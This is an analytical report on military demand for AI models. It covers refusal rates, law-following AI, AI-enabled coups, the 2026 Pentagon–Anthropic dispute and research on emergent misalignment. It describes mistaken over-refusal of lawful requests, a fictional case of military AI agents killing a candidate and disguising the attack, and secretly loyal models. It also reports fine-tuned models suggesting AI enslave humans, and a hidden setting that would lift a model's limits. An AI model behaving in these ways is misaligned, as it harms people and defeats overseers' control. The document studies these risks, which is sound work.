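Whether 500 interruptions are too many depends on how much harm each one does. At the headquarters, the model mistakenly refuses about 55 requests for every unlawful one it stops. Those 55 refusals are easily justified by preventing a war crime if each one means that a captain spends five minutes writing the paragraph personally, but they may be far too many if a medic gets no answer while a casualty bleeds. A force could reasonably want different settings for the two jobs.

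Comparing the model with two other invented ones shows what a demand for fewer refusals could buy.

| Model | Lawful requests refused | Unlawful requests refused | Unlawful requests carried out | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 500 | 9 | 1 | 509 |
| Selective | 50 | 8 | 2 | 58 |
| Compliant | 10 | 1 | 9 | 11 |

A buyer who wanted only "minimal refusal rates" would choose the compliant model. Most commanders would probably prefer the selective one if they saw the whole table, since it stops eight of the ten unlawful requests with a tenth of the cautious model's mistakes. Moving from the selective to the cautious model would stop one more unlawful request but cause 450 more interruptions. The compliant model would rank first on EdgeRunner's benchmark, which has no equivalent of the third and fourth columns. To fill those in, someone would have to write unlawful requests as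 realistic as the veterans' lawful ones and ask military lawyers to label both.

The example spreads unlawful requests evenly over time, which is artificial and favours the commander. In practice they would cluster. A headquarters might receive none for ten years and then, in one week under a particular leader, receive little else. The record of refusals from those ten years would make the safeguard look worthless shortly before it was needed.

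### AI henchmen

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents with government power should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which avoid crimes that might get their boss into trouble but commit others when it helps.

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical president in 2032 who is losing an election. Through an AI adviser, she sends an order to "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of military AI agents that specializes in sensitive operations. The agents find out when her opponent's self-driving campaign bus will cross a bridge in Michigan, take control of it and steer it over the edge, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers to hide the source. According to the article, human SEALs would have a legal duty to refuse this order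 and could face punishment if they obeyed. Machines do not fear punishment, which is the same gap found in Feaver's account of delegation.

*Law-Following AI* would have agents give priority to the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules against injuring people, rather than obey every regulation. An agent could still act when the law was uncertain if it judged the risk acceptable. The government would have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before deploying it in a sensitive role, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could make this a condition of funding. They are most confident in applying their proposal to coercive power at home, such as surveillance, policing and prisons. The longer article also names the military as an area with high potential for abuse, but it develops its argument much less for armed conflict. An order to bomb a bridge that both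 soldiers and refugees use is harder to classify as legal or illegal than an order to kill a candidate.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials would let someone seize a state by force without the cooperation of many people. Coup leaders have always needed that cooperation, and some of the people they rely on may refuse, stall or tell a journalist. The three researchers worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader, systems with loyalties that somebody has secretly trained into them, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems. They want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with a coup.

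On this view, soldiers' ability to refuse orders protects the whole political system. The poll results suggest this protection is weaker than one would like, but a coup planner still can't know in advance which soldiers will refuse. If thousands of copies of one model replace those soldiers, the planner can test one copy to learn whether the rest would refuse.

Both arguments concern systems more capable than today's chatbots, and the Michigan bus scenario is fictional. But preparing for such a case has little downside if the refusal is narrow enough. For example, a model that refuses to help kill an election candidate would not interfere with an honest commander's ordinary work.

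### Keeping legal judgement with people

Many officials and some critics of the industry would still not let the machine make that judgement. Albergotti argues that AI companies are unlikely to take responsibility for the outcome of a military operation. People in the armed forces will answer for it, so they will probably decide how to use the technology. Khlaaf fears that the Pentagon wants safeguards gone, but she also objects to private companies making decisions about warfare, including the choice of guardrails, that are "ultimately state obligations". Her criticism applies to a supplier whether it removes a refusal or insists on it.

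A model also lacks the information to judge many orders, even if it can apply the law accurately. Whether troops may attack a warehouse depends on who is inside, what it stores and what else they could attack instead, but the model has only the information that people type in or connect to it. A dishonest user can describe a political rival as a terrorist. The user can also divide the work, asking one copy of the model for a bus timetable and another for weaknesses in a brand of self-driving software, so that no copy receives an obviously criminal request. Human staffs have the same problem, but their members talk to one another and remember earlier odd requests.

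The law is a difficult standard to apply to AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that much of it depends on human concepts, such as intent, that don't apply straightforwardly to AI. *Law-Following AI* argues that courts already infer intent from outward evidence and could do so from an agent's instructions and written reasoning. A legislature could also write rules for AI that leave intent out. It is harder to decide whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow. If the president's lawyers declare an operation legal, an agent that defers to them gives little protection against the president, but one that overrules them puts its own or its developer's reading of the law above an elected government's. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch among the questions they have yet to resolve.

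The fear of coups can also count against refusal. Whoever decides what a model refuses could train it to refuse the lawful orders of a legitimate government. A model secretly loyal to someone else might refuse such orders, and observers could mistake its refusals for moral objections.

Refusals may weaken human judgement. Officers who know that a model refuses unlawful requests may start to treat its compliance as legal clearance, and automation bias makes this fairly likely. In the invented example, the cautious model carried out one unlawful request in ten. If staff had stopped checking requests because the model usually refused the unlawful ones, nobody would have reviewed the one it carried out.

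O'Keefe and colleagues reject the idea that giving a machine duties relieves people of responsibility. They think developers and users should remain responsible for making sure that their agents follow the law. If agents have no duties, a government can escape an obligation just by moving a job from a person to a machine. This argument is persuasive about blame, but it doesn't help much with the missing facts.

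The disagreement is smaller when a person can do the task the model refuses. If a staff officer can still write the order personally, a refusal returns the decision to someone who can go to prison for it, without blocking the order. People who insist on human accountability say they want this. But if no person could do the job in time, as with a swarm of several hundred drones, a refusal does block the commander. Such systems would also be the most useful in a coup, because they need the fewest willing people. The cases for and against refusal therefore both get stronger as machines replace more of the staff.

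The human rule seems a better model for military AI than either extreme. An AI following it would answer the veterans' questions about ambushes and explosives, presume that ordinary orders are lawful, and openly refuse a short list of acts, such as killing prisoners or attacking the country's own elected institutions. It would miss many unlawful orders, as soldiers do, but it would also produce few of the mistaken refusals that make commanders want to remove its ability to refuse altogether.

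The Army already tells soldiers who receive a doubtful order to ask for clarification and then, if they can, to ask a lawyer. A model could similarly send a doubtful request to a legal officer instead of refusing it. If the cautious model in the example sent a lawyer all 509 requests it refuses each month, reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, roughly a week's work. That would be manageable for a peacetime headquarters but not for a unit under fire. The arrangement also depends on lawyers who feel free to say no, and in February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, claiming they would be "roadblocks".

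## Who may limit or change the model, the supplier or the commander?

A supplier can also limit a model by contract, without training it to refuse anything. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about two such limits. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon leaders replied that only the law should limit how the military uses a product it has bought.

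### From a contract to a blacklist

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which had taken 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute.

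The Pentagon's usage policy was already looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two exclusions had been in the policy throughout, but only as written terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and the monitoring program in Claude Gov could only record risk scores, which the company couldn't see either.

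In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's memo of January 2026 later extended to every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

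Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

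Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

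The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo by Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first law, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a temporary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allows.

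Lin's findings about the technology matter most for the question of control. Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the government did not rebut this. To change Claude Gov, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic, and Lin thought this distrust rested mainly on the company's public statements. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

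The other case, under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing, went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The law firm Jones Walker reports that the court also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before delivery as well as after.

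Lin's finding has a limit, because a company that can't alter a model after delivery has still trained it, and might have trained in behaviour that the buyer's tests would miss. Lin noted that the government never explained in the record why its own tests would be inadequate. But Huamani reports that Justice Department lawyers argued before Lin in July that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware.

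Two of the three appeal judges took a similar view at the hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third, Karen Henderson, said she did "not see any evidence of maliciousness", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. The black-box problem is real, but the other language models the Pentagon was replacing Claude with have it too. It is a good reason to test every model hard, but it justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company is also less trustworthy than its competitors.

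On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Henderson dissented.

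On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint, but CCIA is a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The petition still seemed to be pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

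For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling struck down the wider boycott and the designation under the 2010 law, and the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

### What the replacements agreed to

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, including everything on Maven, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. A delay of a few weeks is minor, but it suggests how deeply one supplier's model was embedded in classified systems.

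Axios reports that three other model-makers accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Only OpenAI's terms are public in any detail, and they leave the company with a surprising amount of control.

| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI | Google and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Many, but never the two exclusions | All lawful purposes, with limits tied to law and Pentagon policy | All lawful purposes |
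| Supplier's access to the running model | None | Runs it in the cloud | Not public |
| Filters | A monitor that can't intervene | Run and updated by OpenAI | Not public, though both removed some restrictions for GenAI.mil |
| Supplier's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers help the government, with safety researchers "in the loop" | Not public |

OpenAI lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two nearly match Anthropic's exclusions. OpenAI also says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

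Anthropic defined its own exclusions, which applied whatever the law allowed, whereas OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every attack, OpenAI's limit may prohibit little. OpenAI relies more on running its models only in the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This obstacle is sensible but incomplete, because a model on a distant server could still choose targets for any drone with a working link.

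OpenAI also says that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so that a later change would not loosen the limits. But in the wording it has published, the weapons directive is the only policy with a version date, and that date appears in a sentence about testing. A government lawyer could plausibly argue that "Department policy" means whatever the policy is at the time, which may matter when the updated directive appears.

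The surveillance terms became firmer within days. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI says the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the service. The word "intentional" leaves some room for surveillance that isn't deliberate. Still, the Pentagon agreed in writing to a limit very close to one that it had just blacklisted Anthropic for demanding.

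The Pentagon cut off a supplier that could not interfere with its model and signed with OpenAI, which runs the filters itself and can update them. If Pentagon leaders mainly feared that a company might switch something off during a war, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them more.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 addresses that fear. In it, the White House told national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system, disable it, degrade it or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether government approval would excuse only the modifications or everything on the list. If it excuses only modifications, OpenAI's filters would conflict with the policy whenever they could block a user, even if the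 Pentagon had agreed to them. Otherwise, the filters could stay with the government's permission. How the Pentagon has reconciled them with the memorandum is not public.

Fudan University in China reports that a Council on Foreign Relations analysis links this clause to the Anthropic dispute. The link is likely, but the clause fits the dispute poorly, because a company already complies if it can't access its model after delivery, and Lin found that Anthropic can't. Anthropic's two exclusions would violate the clause only if a contractual promise counts as a "capability to prevent use".

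A second clause directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The clause also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which means the government no longer wants the contract and normally pays for work already done. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower. It doesn't mention "any lawful use", and a single refusal to sign would hardly amount to a repeated pattern. But companies take their lawyers' warnings seriously, so the clause could discourage exclusions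 that it doesn't clearly forbid.

Agencies can also grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Such a waiver would have been useful in April, when Anthropic released a model called Mythos to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. News reports cited in Lin's order indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying it. The Pentagon was telling two courts at the time that Anthropic was a security risk.

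### The commander's case and the maker's

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability and has little to do with sabotage. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and officers answer to both, but nobody elected Anthropic. Many people may support Anthropic's limits on how its model is used, but they may not support the next company's. For example, a supplier whose owners dislike one of America's allies could write a contract that bars using its model to defend that ally. Most people who sided with Anthropic would probably object, and it would be hard to explain why Anthropic may add limits beyond the law but the other supplier may not.

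Commanders also need to know that a tool will work when they need it. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to an exclusion. Anthropic apparently offered this as flexibility, but a Patriot crew under attack would have no time to call a software company. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and there is no sign that it tried to stop anything, but an officer might reasonably dislike depending on a supplier that questions how its product is used.

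Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows where its product fails. Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. Missile manufacturers also state the temperatures at which their missiles will work, and generals don't consider this a veto. The buyer's own tests are an imperfect substitute because the results may never reach the people using the weapon, as happened with Patriot.

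The company also argued that law changes too slowly, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency might lawfully buy location records for millions of phones, more than its staff could ever read, and a model could turn them into a file on every owner. "Any lawful use" would then permit something that no legislature had considered. The amendment to OpenAI's contract mentions purchased data, which suggests that the Pentagon saw some merit in this concern.

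The argument from expertise supports only one of the two exclusions well, so they need separate judgments. Anthropic is in a good position to know whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. But surveillance would remain objectionable even if the model did it perfectly. Anthropic has no special expertise in how far a democracy should watch its citizens, though it has a seller's right to decline the business. It partly acknowledged this when it said dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

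A limit imposed because a model is unreliable should also end once the model becomes reliable. A contract could name a test in advance and lift the ban when a model passes it. It could also let a senior commander override the ban in writing and accept responsibility for the result. The supplier's warning would remain in place, but the military would make the final decision. Hegseth would presumably have rejected these terms, since he demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, but a less combative buyer might accept them.

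Even if the government is right about who should decide, that is only a reason for it to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do. Democratic control of the military is not a reason to make a contractor with no connection to classified systems stop using Claude.

### How much of this was culture?

Armed forces dislike depending on outsiders, and they teach their members that orders come down a chain of command. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His language suggests that Anthropic's limits were rejected because of military culture, but that may not have been the reason.

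Little in the public record suggests that serving officers wanted the dispute or that the contract's two exclusions had ever blocked an operation. The Pentagon worked with both exclusions in place until autumn 2025, and it cleared Anthropic for secret work during that time. The company says that outside the negotiations it heard only praise for Claude's performance. The president, the defence secretary and an under secretary led the government's side. All three were civilians, although Hegseth, the defence secretary, had once served as an Army National Guard officer. Officers may have resented the limits quietly, or might have done so the first time one got in their way.

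The court filings are weak evidence for the same conclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief for Anthropic by former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another by the former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a research institute. It lists one brief for the government, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Retired officials who choose to file briefs are a poor sample of military opinion, but a threat to deeply held military values would probably have led at least a few generals to support the government.

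**Partisan politics** better explains how harsh the response was. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth promised to replace it with a "more patriotic service". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei attributed the treatment partly to the company's failure to support Trump and its support for AI regulation. OpenAI announced similar red lines and got a contract. Politics explains the original demand less well, because it applied to every supplier, including companies on good terms with the White House. Politics also doesn't explain why Michael was still exchanging drafts after the president announced that the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

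Hard bargaining that failed would explain this better. Negotiators set deadlines and make threats that they would rather not carry out, which would explain Hegseth's contradictory threats in February and Michael's cheerful email in March. After the talks failed, the Pentagon still had a reason to follow through, because three other suppliers were watching. In her legal analysis, Lin similarly concluded that officials wanted to make a "public example" of the company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the industry's fear that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

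Dependence on one supplier probably made the quarrel urgent. Michael told reporters in September that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not there was a dispute. Any buyer in that position, military or civilian, would worry about the seller's terms. The memorandum of June 2026 also criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", although it blames earlier administrations. Dependence alone does not easily explain why the Pentagon kept the same demand for every supplier once it had several models to choose from, since an officer blocked by one model's contract could use another model. One possible reason is that several AI companies broadly share the same red lines, as OpenAI says, in which case having more suppliers protects the Pentagon less than it seems to.

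The difference between the two contracts is all that is left for culture to explain. If Posen is right that military organizations dislike uncertainty and interference, OpenAI's filters should have bothered the Pentagon more than exclusions Anthropic could not enforce. But Pentagon leaders accepted the filters and fought the exclusions. They evidently cared less about a company's power to interfere than about its claim to decide, and OpenAI had given up that claim by tying its limits to law and Pentagon policy. We would expect this from people who think in terms of a chain of command, but a politician might do the same after a company had defied him in public, and this case gives no way to tell which explanation is right. A contracting officer who kept insisting on "any lawful use" under a president who no longer cared about it would be much better evidence of culture.

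## Could military demand change how AI is aligned for everyone?

Military demand would affect civilian users only if it changed something they share with military users, such as a model's training, a company's general rules or the research behind them. When the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, for example, a teacher using Claude to plan lessons had no reason to notice. Military demand could change what the two groups share through revenue, legal and procurement pressure, shared base models, industry and staff norms, or public funding for testing and control research. A supplier could block several of these routes by building a separate military variant, which could satisfy the Pentagon without changing what other customers get.

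### Buying power

Each of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with AI companies had a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing. At that rate, $200 million is about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue. The true share is probably smaller, since the ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend.

The sum mattered more when Anthropic signed, because the same ceiling was about 14 percent of its $1.4 billion revenue for the third quarter of 2025. A young company might make large concessions to a customer of that size. Anthropic's revenue then grew twelvefold in a year while the ceiling did not change. If the military's influence came mainly from money, it should have peaked in 2025 and should be fading now.

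Some suppliers have more at stake than this calculation includes. Grok's developer, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX, which launches military satellites. Google shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with three other companies. Executives at either firm might accept military demands about an AI model to protect a much larger business.

But $200 million is more than enough to pay for retraining an existing model and to make a military variant worthwhile, though it is too little for a company to risk annoying its other customers. On money alone, one would expect suppliers to give the Pentagon its own version and leave the public one unchanged.

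### Legal and procurement pressure

A government can put far more pressure on a supplier than its spending would suggest. Before a judge struck it down, Hegseth's boycott threatened to drive away every Anthropic customer that also sold to the military, and their business could easily have been worth more than the contract.

Such threats are a poor way to change a public model, though, because a company can accept "any lawful use" without retraining its model. Google and xAI also loosened the models themselves, but apparently only for the Pentagon.

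The demand for "objectivity" is more likely to spread to the public's models, because it concerns how a model answers. A supplier could meet it with a special version for the government, but would then have to explain why the public was getting a less objective one. Few companies would want to do that, and changing the model for everyone might be easier.

Even so, the Pentagon would be only one of many agencies asking for neutral models, because the White House's July 2025 order covered them all. Developers also had their own reasons to seek neutrality. OpenAI's rules for its models still require them to approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and OpenAI had already included an objective point of view in the first edition of those rules in May 2024, more than a year before the order.

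### One base model, many customers

Base training is so expensive that a developer normally does it once and builds every version of the model on the result, so any military influence at this stage would reach everyone who uses any version.

The most likely conflict is over what to leave out of the training data. Some developers have experimented with removing material on chemical and biological weapons, so that the model never learns it and no prompt can extract it. A defence laboratory that studies nerve agents would want that material kept in. The developer would then have to pay for a second base model, add the material back for one customer in later training, or leave it in for everyone and rely on refusals and filters to keep it from the public. No defence customer is publicly known to have asked for this. If one did, the developer would be tempted to leave the material in for everyone,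 because that is the cheapest option.

Later training is easier to keep separate, but research since 2025 has shown that a small amount of it can have surprisingly wide effects. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the new version wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

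The 20 percent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. That rate is still alarming for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect without code. The researchers wrote about 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. The copies trained on correct answers stayed well behaved, but the others became broadly misaligned. One trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than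 obvious ones. Inside the misaligned models, the researchers found a pattern of activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

Schreiber and Goldstein then tested how common the problem is. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on insecure code and matching copies on secure code, then compared how each pair completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two models became reliably misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Alignment dropped more in models that started out better aligned. Other research also finds the effect inconsistent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in two families of open models, insecure code had this effect only on versions specialized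 for programming. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect varied a lot from question to question.

Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test whether training a model to refuse soldiers less makes it malicious, though they raise a similar possibility in their introduction, where a defence ministry trains a model out of excessive refusals and accidentally gets one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. Their models learned to write insecure code, and those at OpenAI learned to give people bad advice. By contrast, a model that learns to explain correctly to a platoon leader how insurgents plan an ambush isn't learning to do anything bad.

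The closest test is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI never trained to refuse. Wang and colleagues gave it a misalignment score of 7 percent. Its bad answers fell into a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. The model showed no general malice, which is reassuring, but a hospital still wouldn't want to deploy it. The comparison is also imperfect, because a military variant would more likely be a model that had learned to refuse and was then trained not to.

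Another of their results should worry a military buyer more. When they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, a reasoning model without safety training became substantially more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart. Removing refusals may therefore make a variant more prone to misalignment if later training goes wrong.

Fine-tuning a military variant wouldn't change the public model, because fine-tuning alters only the copy that receives it. Damage to the variant could spread if the developer mixed the military examples into the training that all its models share, or trained a later public model on the variant's answers, but both are easy to avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Cloud and colleagues showing that misalignment can pass from one model to another when the second is trained on the first's answers.

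The remedies also appear easy to apply. Stopping the training early prevented the problem in Schreiber and Goldstein's models while keeping, on average, 93 percent of what the training was meant to teach. OpenAI fully reversed the effect in a model fine-tuned on insecure code by training it on about 200 harmless examples. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies protections that a company can apply while a customer fine-tunes its model, such as mixing in general safety data. All of these remedies depend on someone checking for the problem, and few outsiders can check a variant that runs on a classified network. The research therefore points mainly to a risk in the Pentagon's own models.

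### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil, which until then had offered only Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both new products may handle sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT Mil for paperwork such as planning, policy and logistics. The portal already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ChatGPT Mil keeps users' data inside its own environment and doesn't train models on it.

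That last arrangement limits much of the military's influence on the models other people use. Companies often learn what users like from their conversations, so more than a million soldiers and officials asking for short, confident answers could gradually pull a shared model in that direction. Their conversations can't have this effect if OpenAI never trains on them.

It is less clear how much ChatGPT Mil differs from the public ChatGPT. The Pentagon described it as "a familiar commercial experience" in a secure setting. According to Albergotti, OpenAI planned in February to keep its standard guardrails, so "Mil" may refer mostly to where the model runs and who can log in. If so, there is no military change to the model's alignment that could spread to other users. Civilian alignment would instead shape military use, since soldiers would be working with a model aligned to a target that a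 company wrote for civilians.

The disputed clause on "minimal refusal rates" also covered only models for national security, not the public ChatGPT. The most direct publicly known demand about how a model should behave was therefore for a separate version of the model.

Suppliers may eventually stop maintaining separate military and civilian models, because each new model means retraining and retesting the military version as well. To save money, a supplier might instead train one model with a hidden setting that lifts its usual limits when its standing instructions identify the user as a verified soldier. Civilians would then be using a model that had also been trained to operate without those limits, and anyone who forged the setting could unlock that behaviour. There is no evidence that any company has done this for the Pentagon.

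### Staff and industry norms

AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom have strong views about military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. OpenAI took months to decide on its GenAI.mil deal, mostly because managers weren't sure employees would accept it, according to Albergotti's sources. Some employees favoured the deal because they didn't want to give Grok an advantage. Albergotti thinks rivals can use Google's quick acceptance of the Pentagon's terms to recruit people who object to those terms.

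Companies have nevertheless loosened their general rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and in February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Both changes came before the July 2025 contracts and applied company-wide. But they changed what the companies were willing to sell, and accepting defence work does not in itself change how a company's chatbot helps with homework.

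Norms could affect training more gradually. Employees who object to military work may leave for companies that avoid it, and those who stay would then have less reason to resist the next request. Or managers may try to keep the objectors by publishing firmer limits for all their models, and military demand would then make public models more restrictive. Albergotti notes that Anthropic's refusal to drop its two exclusions was popular with its staff, so the second possibility is at least as realistic as the first. The evidence for either is mainly anonymous remarks to reporters.

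Complaints from soldiers could also persuade developers that their models refuse too much in general. A trauma surgeon who asks about blast injuries gets some of the same refusals as an Army medic, and might benefit. But civilian customers have complained about needless refusals for years, so it would be hard to attribute any change to the military.

### Public money for testing and control

Defence money may have more influence through research funding than through purchases, because a sum that hardly matters to Anthropic would transform a university laboratory. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has already funded such work through its GARD programme, which began in 2020 and studied how to protect machine-learning systems from inputs designed to fool them. GARD researchers released testing tools that anyone could download.

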